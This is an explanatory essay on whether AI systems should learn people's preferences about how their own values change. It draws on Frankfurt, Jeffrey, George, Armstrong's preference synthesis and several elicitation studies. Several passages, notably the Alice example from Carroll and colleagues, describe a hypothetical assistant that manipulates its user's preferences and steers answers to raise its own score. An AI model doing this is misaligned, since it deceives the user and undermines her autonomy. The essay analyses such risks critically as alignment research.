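# People's Preferences About Their Own Value Change as a Target for AI Systems

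## What it means to have preferences about your own value change

People have preferences about what they want. A smoker may wish the craving would go away, and a student may hope that a year abroad will change her tastes. Philosophers and economists have written about such preferences since the 1970s. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, have suggested that an AI should also learn these preferences and respect them whenever its actions might change what a person values.

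In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the example of Alice, who has health problems, to show why someone would have preferences about how their own values change. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

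Suppose the designers built the assistant to find out what Alice prefers and act on it. It should refuse her fast food order if it goes by her preferences on the day she was worrying about her health, but place the order if it goes by her preferences on the day she wants the food. Both readings of her preferences may be accurate, so measuring them better would not help. Her preferences differ between the two days, and neither set determines which one the assistant should follow.

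Following the latest request works in most cases, such as when someone orders soup and then switches to salad. But an assistant that always does this cannot carry out an instruction like Alice's, which she gave in order to bind herself later. Always holding her to her original instruction is no better, because the assistant would go on refusing even if her illness cleared up or she learned that the diet was a mistake.

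Carroll and colleagues then consider a worse case, in which developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her as she settles into eating badly. Alice ends up genuinely content, but the earlier Alice would have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation. Here the assistant produced the preference that it then satisfied. This differs from the familiar problem of weighing different people's preferences against each other, where whoever does the weighing usually can't change those preferences first.

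Current methods mostly hide the difficulty because they model what a person wants as a single reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes that never changes. With a fixed rule, the question of which version of Alice to serve doesn't arise. Carroll and colleagues instead use a model in which the AI's actions can change the scoring.

For the fast-food order, it would help the assistant to know whether she is lapsing or has changed her mind. She wants the burger and orders it either way, but her attitude toward wanting it differs. If she is lapsing, she wishes she didn't want it, and if she has changed her mind, she no longer sees anything wrong with wanting it.

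### Wants, wants about wants, and wants about how wants change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, supply most of the vocabulary. They define a preference broadly, as any conscious or unconscious mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. Economists often use a narrower definition, in which a person's choices reveal her preferences. On the broad definition, Alice's craving and her resolution to eat well are both preferences, and acting on one does not make it more genuine than the other.

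A *first-order preference* is a preference about the world or one's own actions, such as wanting dessert. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as which to have, which should take priority when they conflict, or how they should change. A dieter who wants dessert may want her desire to be thinner to take priority. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them.

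A *preference-change preference* is a preference about how one's preferences form or change. A dieter might be delighted to lose her sweet tooth by cutting down on sugar for a month. But if she discovered that her husband had been slipping an appetite suppressant into her coffee, she might be furious about how he had changed her appetite, even though it was now exactly what she had hoped for.

Franklin and colleagues summarize the point as "the ends do not always justify the means" and find the same idea in law and philosophy. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in ways that cause harm. The philosopher Ben Colburn argued that subliminal influence is wrong because it interferes with autonomy, since a person who was unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. His account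 rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character. The legal rule is narrower than the dieter's complaint because it requires harm, and her husband may have improved her health.

A person can also have preferences about how her values change without wanting to end up with any particular value. For example, a student who signs up for an ethics course may have no particular view she hopes to hold by the end, and may even hope to be surprised. But she wants whatever she ends up believing to come from arguments and reading, and she would object if it came from a wish to please the lecturer. People can therefore give an AI guidance about their future values without knowing what those values should be.

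This also applies to the contented Alice. Suppose she had told the assistant at the outset that she was open to caring less about her diet if she learned something new about her health, but not because somebody had talked her out of worrying. The assistant would then have had a reason not to soothe her, without anyone having to establish whether healthy eating is worth the trouble.

People can also have preferences above the second order. They often resolve conflicts among their values differently depending on the circumstances and how the issue is framed, yet they seem to want their ethics to be consistent. Franklin and colleagues suggest counting that wish as a third-order preference.

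### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and George

The philosophical source for most of this is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt called a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. He thought that only humans appear to form second-order desires.

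Frankfurt illustrated the idea with two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and who both always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last attitude, wanting a particular desire to be effective in action, a *second-order volition*. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may feel the same conflicting desires but has no view about which should prevail. An observer who recorded only the drug-taking would find no difference between the two men, so inferring people's values from their behaviour can miss this kind of difference.

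Another of his cases shows the risk of inferring too much from second-order desires. A physician who treats addicts thinks he could help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He therefore wants to want it, but he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. An AI that gave him the drug because he wants to want it would harm him and might not satisfy any desire he has.

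Frankfurt did not claim that these higher-order desires are wise. He wrote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and need not form them from a moral point of view. In his introduction to the volume, Watson objected that Frankfurt's account does not adequately address where second-order attitudes come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lot, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. Watson also doubted that higher-order desires have any special authority, since they are simply further desires unless the person identifies with them in turn.

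Preferences about how one's own values change seem to partly answer the worry about where preferences come from, since a person can object to being conditioned, whatever values the conditioning instils. But a state that can condition what its citizens want can presumably also condition them to approve of conditioning.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on the logic of decision, gave the idea a formal shape in "Preference among Preferences", which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). In his framework preferences hold between propositions. "She prefers abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so it can stand on one side of a preference. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and > for "she prefers". The reluctant smoker then has

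S > A, and also (A > S) > (S > A).

A reluctant smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to have the reverse preference. The notation needs no new kind of mental state to express this, and it can be extended to any number of levels. It is less clear whether a rational person can be in this position. According to one argument, whose assumptions look plausible, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If that is right, the formula makes the reluctant smoker irrational, which is not what Frankfurt meant when he described the unwilling addict.

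The economist David George (1984), in *Meta‐Preferences*, kept the standard definition, on which a person prefers *a* to *b* if she chooses *a* when both are available. By that definition, a smoker who lights up prefers to smoke, so George treated any complaint she has about smoking as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. George (2014), in *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible*, recalled trying to understand why he freely chose things that at some level he would rather not have chosen. Economists took it as obvious that extra options could never leave a person worse off, yet he sometimes felt better with fewer. His explanation was that removing an option can change the preference itself ("out of sight, out of mind") and so can give a person the preference she wanted to have.

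Economists also modeled inner conflict by treating one person as two competing selves, one far-sighted and one short-sighted. George objected that this model shows only that one self gains and the other loses, not whether the person is better off. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, added that two-selves models justify restraining a future self only when that self's capacity to act rationally has clearly broken down. Alice's craving for fast food is not such a breakdown, so the two-selves model gives the assistant no grounds for refusing her. Metapreferences do, provided she still wishes she did not want the food, because she is then one person, not two selves, and refusing serves her by her own standard.

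George held that, on the metapreference approach, a change in someone's preference can count as an unequivocal change in her well-being. That seems right for the lapsing Alice but too strong for the contented Alice, whose view of her own appetite changed along with the appetite. She now considers the change an improvement, but her earlier self would have considered it a disaster.

*Preference Pollution* (George, 2001) argues that markets do a poor job of shaping tastes by economists' own definition of efficiency. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 2001) attributes this to the lack of any recognised property right in one's own preferences. A company that wants to dump waste on someone's land has to deal with the owner, but it owes her nothing if it gives her a craving she would rather not have. As a result, preferences change for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, as judged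 by the people who hold them.

Franklin and colleagues use the economic term *externality* for the same kind of side effect in AI. Commercial recommender systems are designed to influence behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and time on the platform. Behaviour also shapes people's preferences, so over time a system tuned only for clicks can change what people like.

### The proposal

Some alignment researchers' proposals for handling this use three more terms. The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts, so Alice is her assistant's principal. In *value learning*, designers build the system to use evidence, such as the principal's choices and answers to questions, to infer what she wants and act on it, rather than giving it a fixed goal. The *specification target* is what they design the system to satisfy. For Alice, the target might be whatever she asks for now,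 whatever she asked for when she was thinking about her health, or whatever she would ask for after a week's reflection with a doctor to consult. Value learning is a way to find out what a target contains, but it doesn't determine which target to choose.

Observing people's behavior is also not enough to identify their preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong, one of their co-authors, and Sören Mindermann, which shows that no one can learn both an agent's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior without making normative assumptions. Alice's fast-food order, for example, fits a woman who sensibly pursues what she enjoys and fits equally well a woman who wants to be healthy but is bad at it. Choosing between these explanations requires something more, and Alice's own opinion about which of her actions are mistakes is a natural candidate.

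The proposal is to elicit people's meta-preferences about their own value change and have the AI respect them along with their ordinary preferences. An assistant built this way would ask Alice early on what it should do if her values change and what kinds of influence from it she would accept. Armstrong has developed a detailed version called synthesis, which combines preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function.

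Much of the appeal of targeting people's preferences about their own value change is that designers seem not to have to decide which changes are good. With every simpler target, they appear to have to. If they fix the target at Alice's present values, they have in effect decided that her values should not change. If they follow her values wherever they go, they have in effect decided that any change is acceptable, including one their own product caused. If they draw up a list of approved influences, they are still the ones deciding which influences are acceptable.

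Appealing to *idealised preferences* does not help either. These are the preferences a person would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and plenty of time, and many writers on welfare hold that serving someone's true interests means respecting them. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, which not everyone shares. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and would not want a calm, well-informed version of themselves to overrule those preferences. One therefore has to ask a person which conditions she trusts before one can say what her idealised preferences are.

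Designers still have to make some of the decisions. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, so designers must decide how to weigh the two. They must also choose when to ask. Alice's original instruction was already a meta-preference, since it said which of her preferences should win, and her later request to disregard it was another. Meta-preferences resolve her case only if she has a view that covers both occasions, for instance that her changes of mind count when she isn't hungry.

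Whether people have such views, and whether an AI could rely on them, is partly an empirical question. The preferences may be unstable, and Alice might give a different answer next month or if the question were worded differently. They may also be corruptible, since an assistant trained to please her might first get her to approve of its influence. And they may not be detailed enough to act on. For example, Alice may have no opinion on whether soothing her worries counts as help until someone asks her.

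## Asking people how they want their values to change

An assistant that respects Alice's preferences about how her values change has to find out what those preferences are, and her answers may depend on how the questions are worded. She may well say yes to "Shall I reassure you when you worry about your diet?" and no to "Shall I make you care less about your diet?", although both could describe the same behaviour.

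A quick question about how someone wants their values to change misses much of what they care about. A long conversation brings out more, but it also gives the questioner more opportunity to influence them.

### Short questions

Armstrong limits the questioner's influence by keeping the questions short. He looks for *partial preferences*, which compare two possibilities that differ in only one respect within a person's mental model of a situation. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is an example. A meta-preference can take the same form, as when someone wishes she were more generous than she is. The method also needs the *weight* of each preference, meaning how strongly the person holds it relative to her others.

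At any given moment, a person has very few preferences in mind about how their values should change. Alice in her kitchen may be thinking only about dinner. Watching her for a few days would add some more, but not nearly enough to guide an AI, so the obvious remedy is to ask her. Armstrong worries that people's values are easy to shift. A question can start someone thinking along particular lines and so create a preference that she did not have before, and longer exchanges can create more extreme preferences. An AI that will later be judged by the answers would also have a reason to steer them.

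He therefore defines a person's basic preferences by her answers to *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that leave her in roughly her ordinary state of mind. They can ask her to imagine situations some way from her immediate experience, such as living in space with her family, but they can't depend on a lengthy description, which might itself sway her. Asking Alice "If my reassurance made you stop worrying about your health, would you be glad?" would qualify, but not after a twenty-minute talk on the harms of anxiety. The talk might change her answer, and it would be hard to tell whether it had informed her or worn her down.

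The answer should be short too. A reply that follows a long chain of reasoning combines several partial preferences, and Armstrong wants to keep such composite answers separate from simple ones. Questions about value change seem especially likely to produce composite answers. If Alice were asked whether she would like to care less about her health, she might think of her mother's illness, then the evenings she has spent worrying, then what her doctor would say, and her "no" would reflect all three.

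Armstrong's full construction involves millions of partial preferences that no one ever observes, far too many to ask a real person about, so an AI would mostly have to predict what the person would say if asked. The one-step hypothetical then serves mainly to define what the AI is trying to predict. Predicting an answer leaves the person undisturbed, but the predicted answer still depends on the wording of the question.

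Some one-step hypotheticals concern extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, or what people should do if plants turned out to be conscious. Armstrong gives less weight to people's answers to these. Everyday concepts depend on many associations that no longer hold in strange enough situations, so a conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense. Some answers also rest on factual mistakes. People often imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for good, when in fact they would get used to it. And where evidence is sparse and unreliable, the designers' prior assumptions largely determine the result. Armstrong acknowledges that this discount comes from the procedure, which would apply it even if the person felt completely certain about an extreme case.

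This has an awkward consequence for preferences about value change. Alice can easily imagine liking salad more, but she probably can't accurately imagine what it would be like to stop caring about her children or her religion. By Armstrong's reasoning, her answers about those changes should therefore count for less, yet they are presumably the changes she would most want an AI not to cause. Armstrong does suggest giving ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value, so that an AI tends to avoid them when it can. This would give her some protection, but other considerations could outweigh it.

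### Stating and choosing

People also learn what others want by watching what they choose. Economists call this evidence *revealed* preference, as opposed to the *stated* preferences people put into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests which gives an AI a better idea of what someone wants.

Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States through an online platform and analysed results from 267 of them. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, for example between a certain payment and a gamble on a larger one. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the task. The researchers set up two agents for each subject using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, giving one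 the 13 choices and the other the written instructions. Finally, the subjects made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how often each agent had picked the same lottery as the subject. Either agent's picks could determine a subject's bonus payment, so subjects had a reason to write carefully.

The agent with the choices matched 74% of the subjects' later decisions, and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. An agent with no information about the subject matched 65%, so most of the success came from predicting what people in general tend to choose. Two choices did as well as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from a set designed to expose departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. With two choices from the easy problems, the agent matched only 68%.

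Ellis and Huang then had Claude write a description of each subject's preferences from the same 13 choices. An agent that followed these descriptions matched 73% of decisions, about as many as an agent given the choices. So written instructions can convey the information in the choices, but people have trouble writing them. The subjects' instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. People whose choices departed from expected utility theory more often were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions, and accuracy dropped more with the instructions. Ellis and Huang interpret this to mean that such people have more complicated preferences, which take more explaining.

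The subjects also misjudged which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When asked to hand over the decisions to one of the two agents, 56% of subjects, leaving out the ties, picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their beliefs about the agents' accuracy. If people decide how an AI should learn about them, they may sincerely prefer a method that leads it to understand them less well, such as relying on what they tell it.

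These results concern lotteries, and the test of what people want is their later choices. Ellis and Huang note that when choices and statements diverge, for instance because people overvalue immediate rewards, it may be unclear which reflect a person's true preferences. Frankfurt's unwilling addict shows why this matters. His past drug-taking would predict his future drug-taking almost perfectly, while a written statement that he wants to be free of the habit would predict it badly. By this test, his statement would be the poorer guide to what he wants.

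### Why choices reveal little about value change

People mostly choose between things they can have or do, and rarely between values they could hold. For example, a menu lets Alice choose between a burger and a salad, but not whether to want the salad.

People sometimes act to change or protect their own values. The student signs up for the ethics course, a smoker throws out his cigarettes, and Alice instructs her assistant to refuse later requests. But each action has other possible explanations. The student may need the credits, and the smoker may be short of money. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to these actions too, so inferring a meta-preference from one requires an assumption about why the person is trying to change what she wants.

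Such actions are also rare. Ellis and Huang could collect 13 lottery choices from each subject in one sitting and then 13 more to check their predictions. Someone might decide to reshape her character only a few times in her life, each time in different circumstances, so researchers would have little data to learn from and none to test their predictions.

Preferences about how one's values change are the hardest to infer from behaviour. If the dieter never finds out what her husband put in her coffee, she will behave like a woman who has happily lost her sweet tooth. Similarly, the contented Alice's fast-food orders don't show whether she would have objected beforehand to being soothed.

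To respect such preferences, an AI must therefore rely mostly on what people say. This is unreliable if people state their preferences as poorly as Ellis and Huang's subjects did. They had a simple task, a record of their own decisions to consult and money at stake. Someone describing how she would like her character to develop over the next ten years has none of these advantages and would probably do worse, although Ellis and Huang did not test this.

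### Longer conversations

An interviewer can help people say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, studied people trying to describe the social media feed they wanted. They argue that people usually fail to foresee the decisions a description has to settle, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. People tend to think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step.

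All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of two ways of producing a second description. One group read guidance on what to consider, such as the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it and what to leave out. A language model asked the other group in turn about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. After each answer, these participants rated how important it was for the feed to follow it. These ratings resemble the weights that Armstrong wants. A program then built two feeds for each participant out of real posts from the social network Bluesky, one from each description, and the participant compared them without being told which was which.

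Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed that came from the interview, 29% preferred the feed from their first attempt, and 23% had no preference. Written guidance gave no reliable improvement: 33% preferred the feed they made with it, 28% preferred their first, and 37% had no preference. A single follow-up question in the interview often accounted for the improvement. For example, one person had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. The interviewer asked, learned that it was northeast Ohio, and the resulting feed contained local news.

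Popowski and colleagues also found signs that the interview changed people's standards. Interviewed participants gave lower ratings than the written-guidance group even to posts in their first feed, which they had described before the interview began. The odds of a higher rating for these posts were about 1.36 times as great in the written-guidance group. The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and so made them more demanding. Alternatively, the first feed may have looked worse next to a better one, since participants judged the two together.

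*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system whose purpose is to help users reflect on a value such as respect. The system shows the user a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the user says what is respectful or disrespectful about each one. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user replies and can revise earlier answers. Next, the system looks for an example it can't judge confidently and asks the user about it. Finally, the language model uses the full conversation to predict how the user would judge new examples.

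In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small simulated orchard behaved respectfully towards other agents. Each then labelled 50 scenarios, some of which the researchers used to check the system's predictions. The reflective system reached 68% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, against 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to put at risk, and the figures were 65% and 53%. The size of that gain is very uncertain with so few participants, and the researchers estimate it at between 4 and 27 points. In the car dilemmas, a simple neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person did better than the conversational system, reaching 79%.

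Interviews afterwards showed that the participants' idea of respect had developed as they used the system. Several began with simple rules about keeping to one's own part of the orchard and ended with more complicated ones. Blair and colleagues name five people who reconsidered their definitions after seeing features the language model suggested. They regard this as evidence that reflective dialogue is valuable, and it may be. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so if the model's suggestions changed what someone meant by respect, predictions that used the transcript would benefit from the change. Part of the improvement in accuracy could therefore come from the system's influence on the people whose labels it was predicting.

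Armstrong's rule about short questions would exclude both systems. In the orchard study, the conversation alone lasted 16 minutes on average. But the written guidance in the feed study shows that people may add little to their descriptions when no one questions them. Whether an interview's influence is a problem depends partly on what the participant thinks of it. She may feel that the questions helped her discover what she had meant all along, or that the model put ideas into her head. Her view is itself a preference about how her values change, and researchers could ask about it after the interview. Neither study included that question.

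### Asking whether a change would make someone wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, came closer to asking about value change directly. They wanted to combine many people's values into a target for training language models, but objected to voting or averaging because people's values improve as they learn, and an average would cut off that learning. Their procedure, *moral graph elicitation*, asks people which changes from one value to another are gains in wisdom.

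They use "value" to mean something a person pays attention to when she makes a choice, and which matters to her beyond the practical needs of the moment. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it's open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only her concern for quiet expresses a value, because it reflects what she cherishes about the friendship.

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices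 they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It wrote up the answers as a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could correct the card. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. In one, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the underlying aim was a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these better than discipline alone. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, or that they were not sure. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what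 mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. These links form the *moral graph*, and the researchers propose training models on the values it ranks highest.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. Participants' judgments were largely consistent, with only one small loop among the links. The researchers left out about 4% of cases because they could find no value that reconciled the conflict. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well.

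Another 89% figure bears more directly on value change, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main account, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their own value was in a fair position. In an appendix, they report the same result as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. Agreeing that the vote was fair commits people to much less than preferring the other value to their own, and only that preference would suggest that they accept a change in their own values.

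The story judgments have the same weakness. Participants judged whether someone else had become wiser, and a person can think so without wanting to change in the same way. She might agree that a man who gave up his ambitions for a quiet life had become wiser and still want to keep her own. Participants were also judging values for a chatbot's replies, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a machine and for a human may differ.

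The stories may also have influenced the verdicts. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants a story that runs in the opposite direction could test this. The near absence of loops suggests that participants didn't simply approve of whatever they read, but only if GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions for the same pairs of values. The study also collected few verdicts. Its 500 participants read three stories each, which gives at most 1,500 verdicts, or an average of no more than 15 per link.

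The format also leaves out any cause of a change other than insight. The contented Alice's history would fit it well, as the story of a woman who realises that what she wanted from healthy eating was peace of mind, and that she can have it by worrying less. A participant might well call that a gain in wisdom, without being told that an assistant had spent months soothing her because soothing raised its score.

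One transcript shows what can go wrong in the interview. A Christian participant, whose first answer was that abortion is murder, received a card saying that the chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people of other faiths to follow theirs. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and it accepted her approval, which she limited to "only with fellow Christians". But the card left out this clearly stated condition, and Klingefjord and colleagues were building a shared target for models that would serve everyone.

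They hope that a highly capable AI could one day add new values and links to such a graph, with people checking each proposed step. This would let people approve changes in the values an AI acts on, but it would depend heavily on how well they can judge a persuasive story.

An AI that serves one person would need a more personal version of the method, in which she judges stories about changes to her own values. The stories would vary both how the change came about and where it led. Alice, for example, could read one version in which new medical evidence eased her worries and another in which her assistant eased them to keep her happy. But a story about one's own transformation has to be fairly long, and Armstrong's questions are designed to be short because a long description might sway the listener.

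## How Armstrong's method combines meta-preferences with ordinary preferences

Suppose an AI has gathered Alice's answers to thousands of short questions. She likes fast food, wants to be healthy, hates nagging and wishes she thought about food less. Some of these answers conflict, and some are about her other preferences. The AI needs a way to turn them into a single goal before it can act on them.

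In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's meta-preferences with her ordinary preferences, a process he calls synthesis. It produces a utility function for that person. The function assigns a number to every way that the world, and she herself, might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. His earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* contains a more formal version. There he said he wanted an adequate answer and distrusted elegant ones. An adequate answer avoids anything that would be a disaster by the person's current values, and it gives every strongly held value or meta-value a strong influence unless her other values strongly oppose it. Armstrong thought that theories such as hedonic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, are complete only because they ignore most of what people care about.

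### Why behaviour is not enough

The agenda starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They treated a person's behaviour as the product of what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. Both are unknown, and many combinations of the two produce the same actions. Alice's order could come from a rational woman who wants burgers, one who wants to avoid them and always does the opposite of what would serve her, or one who wants nothing and acts out of habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each of these explanations can fit any behaviour.

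Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. Each of the three accounts is a description of what Alice does plus a trivial rule, so it is about as simple as an account of her behaviour can be. Most people would believe instead that she wants to be healthy and has a weakness for salty food when she is tired. That account needs extra detail about her weaknesses, so favouring simplicity counts against it.

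People can deal with one another because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. For example, almost everyone agrees that alcohol makes people less rational. An AI also needs some assumption of this kind.

Armstrong assumes that preferences are the comparisons people make inside their own mental models. This definition can distinguish people who behave identically, such as Frankfurt's two addicts, because only the unwilling addict pictures himself free of the craving and prefers that. Armstrong acknowledges that this definition is his choice and that nothing in nature requires it.

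The choice means Armstrong has to work out what people's thoughts are about. If Alice wishes she were rich, the AI has to know which features of the world correspond to "rich". Armstrong suggests testing this empirically, by checking whether something in a person's mind reliably predicts something outside it. He doesn't think this always requires reading brains, since a person's statements are a good guide to her mental models when she has no reason to lie. In a podcast with the Future of Life Institute, he called this the most important part of the project because it defines the pieces that go into the synthesis, although people tend to have stronger opinions about how to fit them together.

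### From partial preferences to one function

Alice's answers cover only the situations that someone asked her about, so an AI that respected all of them would still have no guidance in a new situation. Armstrong therefore has the AI group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. For example, a fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft in any world. That aversion would still cover only one concern, and her other preferences would cover the rest.

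Armstrong expects ordinary machine learning to do most of the sorting, but meta-preferences can help. A person who would like to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and if she feels strongly about it, the AI can use her idea to separate her biases from her other preferences.

The next step is to put the groups on a common scale. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends copying the trade-offs people actually make rather than deciding in advance how they ought to make them. The AI therefore has to imagine the person in situations where she has satisfied only some of her preferences. After a week of restaurant meals, for instance, Alice might give up a burger for very little in return.

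In the June version, the AI then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds up the results. Armstrong expected this to resolve most contradictions, because people's preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

By September Armstrong had concluded that the weighted sum fails, and he explained why in *Toy model piece #5*. In his example, with evening activities in place of his letters, someone prefers a walk to reading, and prefers both to scrolling on her phone. She also prefers reading to television and online shopping. All five preferences have weight 1. In the sum, each comparison adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. The walk wins twice and scores 1. Reading wins three times, loses once and also scores 1. The two tie,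 although she prefers the walk to reading. If the AI also learned that she prefers reading to video games, reading would overtake the walk. So an option's score depends partly on how many questions the AI happened to ask about it.

Armstrong's replacement works as if each comparison were a spring that pushes two options apart by a distance equal to its weight. The AI looks for the utility function U that leaves the springs under the least total strain. For simple pairs, that means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

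w × (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²,

where w is the weight of the comparison. A walk now ends up two-thirds of a point above reading, and reading two-thirds above scrolling. The weight appears twice because Armstrong gives it two jobs. A low weight means that the person only slightly prefers one option, and also that she doesn't much mind if the AI gets the order wrong. He thinks the two usually go together in people, though they need not in other agents.

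If a person has never compared anything in one group of options with anything in another, even indirectly, their comparisons don't determine the groups' relative value. Armstrong then sets the average of each group to the same value. This could matter for preferences about value change. Alice may have compared meals with other meals, and ways of influencing her with other ways of influencing her, without ever weighing a better dinner against a gentler form of persuasion. A convention the designers picked would then set the trade-off between them.

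### Preferences about oneself

Some preferences are about what kind of person one is. For example, Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, and he separately wants some human to understand them. He calls the first an *identity preference* and suspects that such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world.

Armstrong suggests using a smoothed minimum to combine identity preferences, so that the result stays close to whichever preference is doing worst. In a sum, a large enough gain on one preference can make up for the complete loss of another. Suppose Alice cares about her health and about running her own life. If the AI adds the two, it may take over every decision she makes, provided her health improves enough. Scores of 10 and 0 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but their minimum is 0 rather than 5. Armstrong adds that the person's own trade-offs should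 ultimately decide how the preferences combine, so the minimum is only a starting point.

Identity preferences include what Armstrong calls *gratifications*, preferences about how one achieves something. A chess player may want to win by a brilliant sacrifice and be disappointed by a win on time. The dieter whose husband tampered with her coffee could have a similar complaint. Armstrong's utility function can accommodate it because he defines the function over histories as well as present states. It can therefore assign different values to two worlds in which she has the same appetite but acquired it differently.

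### How meta-preferences change the weights

The AI first combines a person's meta-preferences into one overall view, the same way it combines her ordinary preferences. It then raises the weights of the preferences she endorses, lowers the weights of those she would rather not have, and builds the utility function from the adjusted weights. In *Moral as a preference label*, Armstrong gives the example of people who think that the preferences they call moral should count for more than their selfish ones. This meta-preference covers a whole class of preferences, and people often disagree about which ones belong in that class.

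For this to work, the meta-preferences must be ordered so that each refers only to those below it. A higher preference doesn't always override a lower one, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a stricter model, in which higher-order preferences always take precedence and a tendency counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. That model would give an AI a clear answer about the unwilling addict, but it would also let even a very weak wish to be a different person override everything the person loves.

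The agenda contains no formula for the adjustment, but the earlier post has one. The AI lists statements that the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon", and estimates a weight W for each, from 0 to 100. It also estimates how strongly each statement v supports or opposes another statement x, as an endorsement θ(v, x) between −1 and 1. Then it arranges the statements in some order and works through them, giving each an adjusted weight

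W*(x) = max(0, W(x) + Σ θ(v, x) W*(v)),

where the sum covers the statements v that come earlier in the order. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The adjusted weights decide how much each basic goal counts in the final function.

The floor is at zero because not wanting to care about something differs from wanting its opposite. A man who agrees that "I'm not worried about my weight" is rejecting the desire to be slim, which can cancel that desire but shouldn't give him a desire to be fat.

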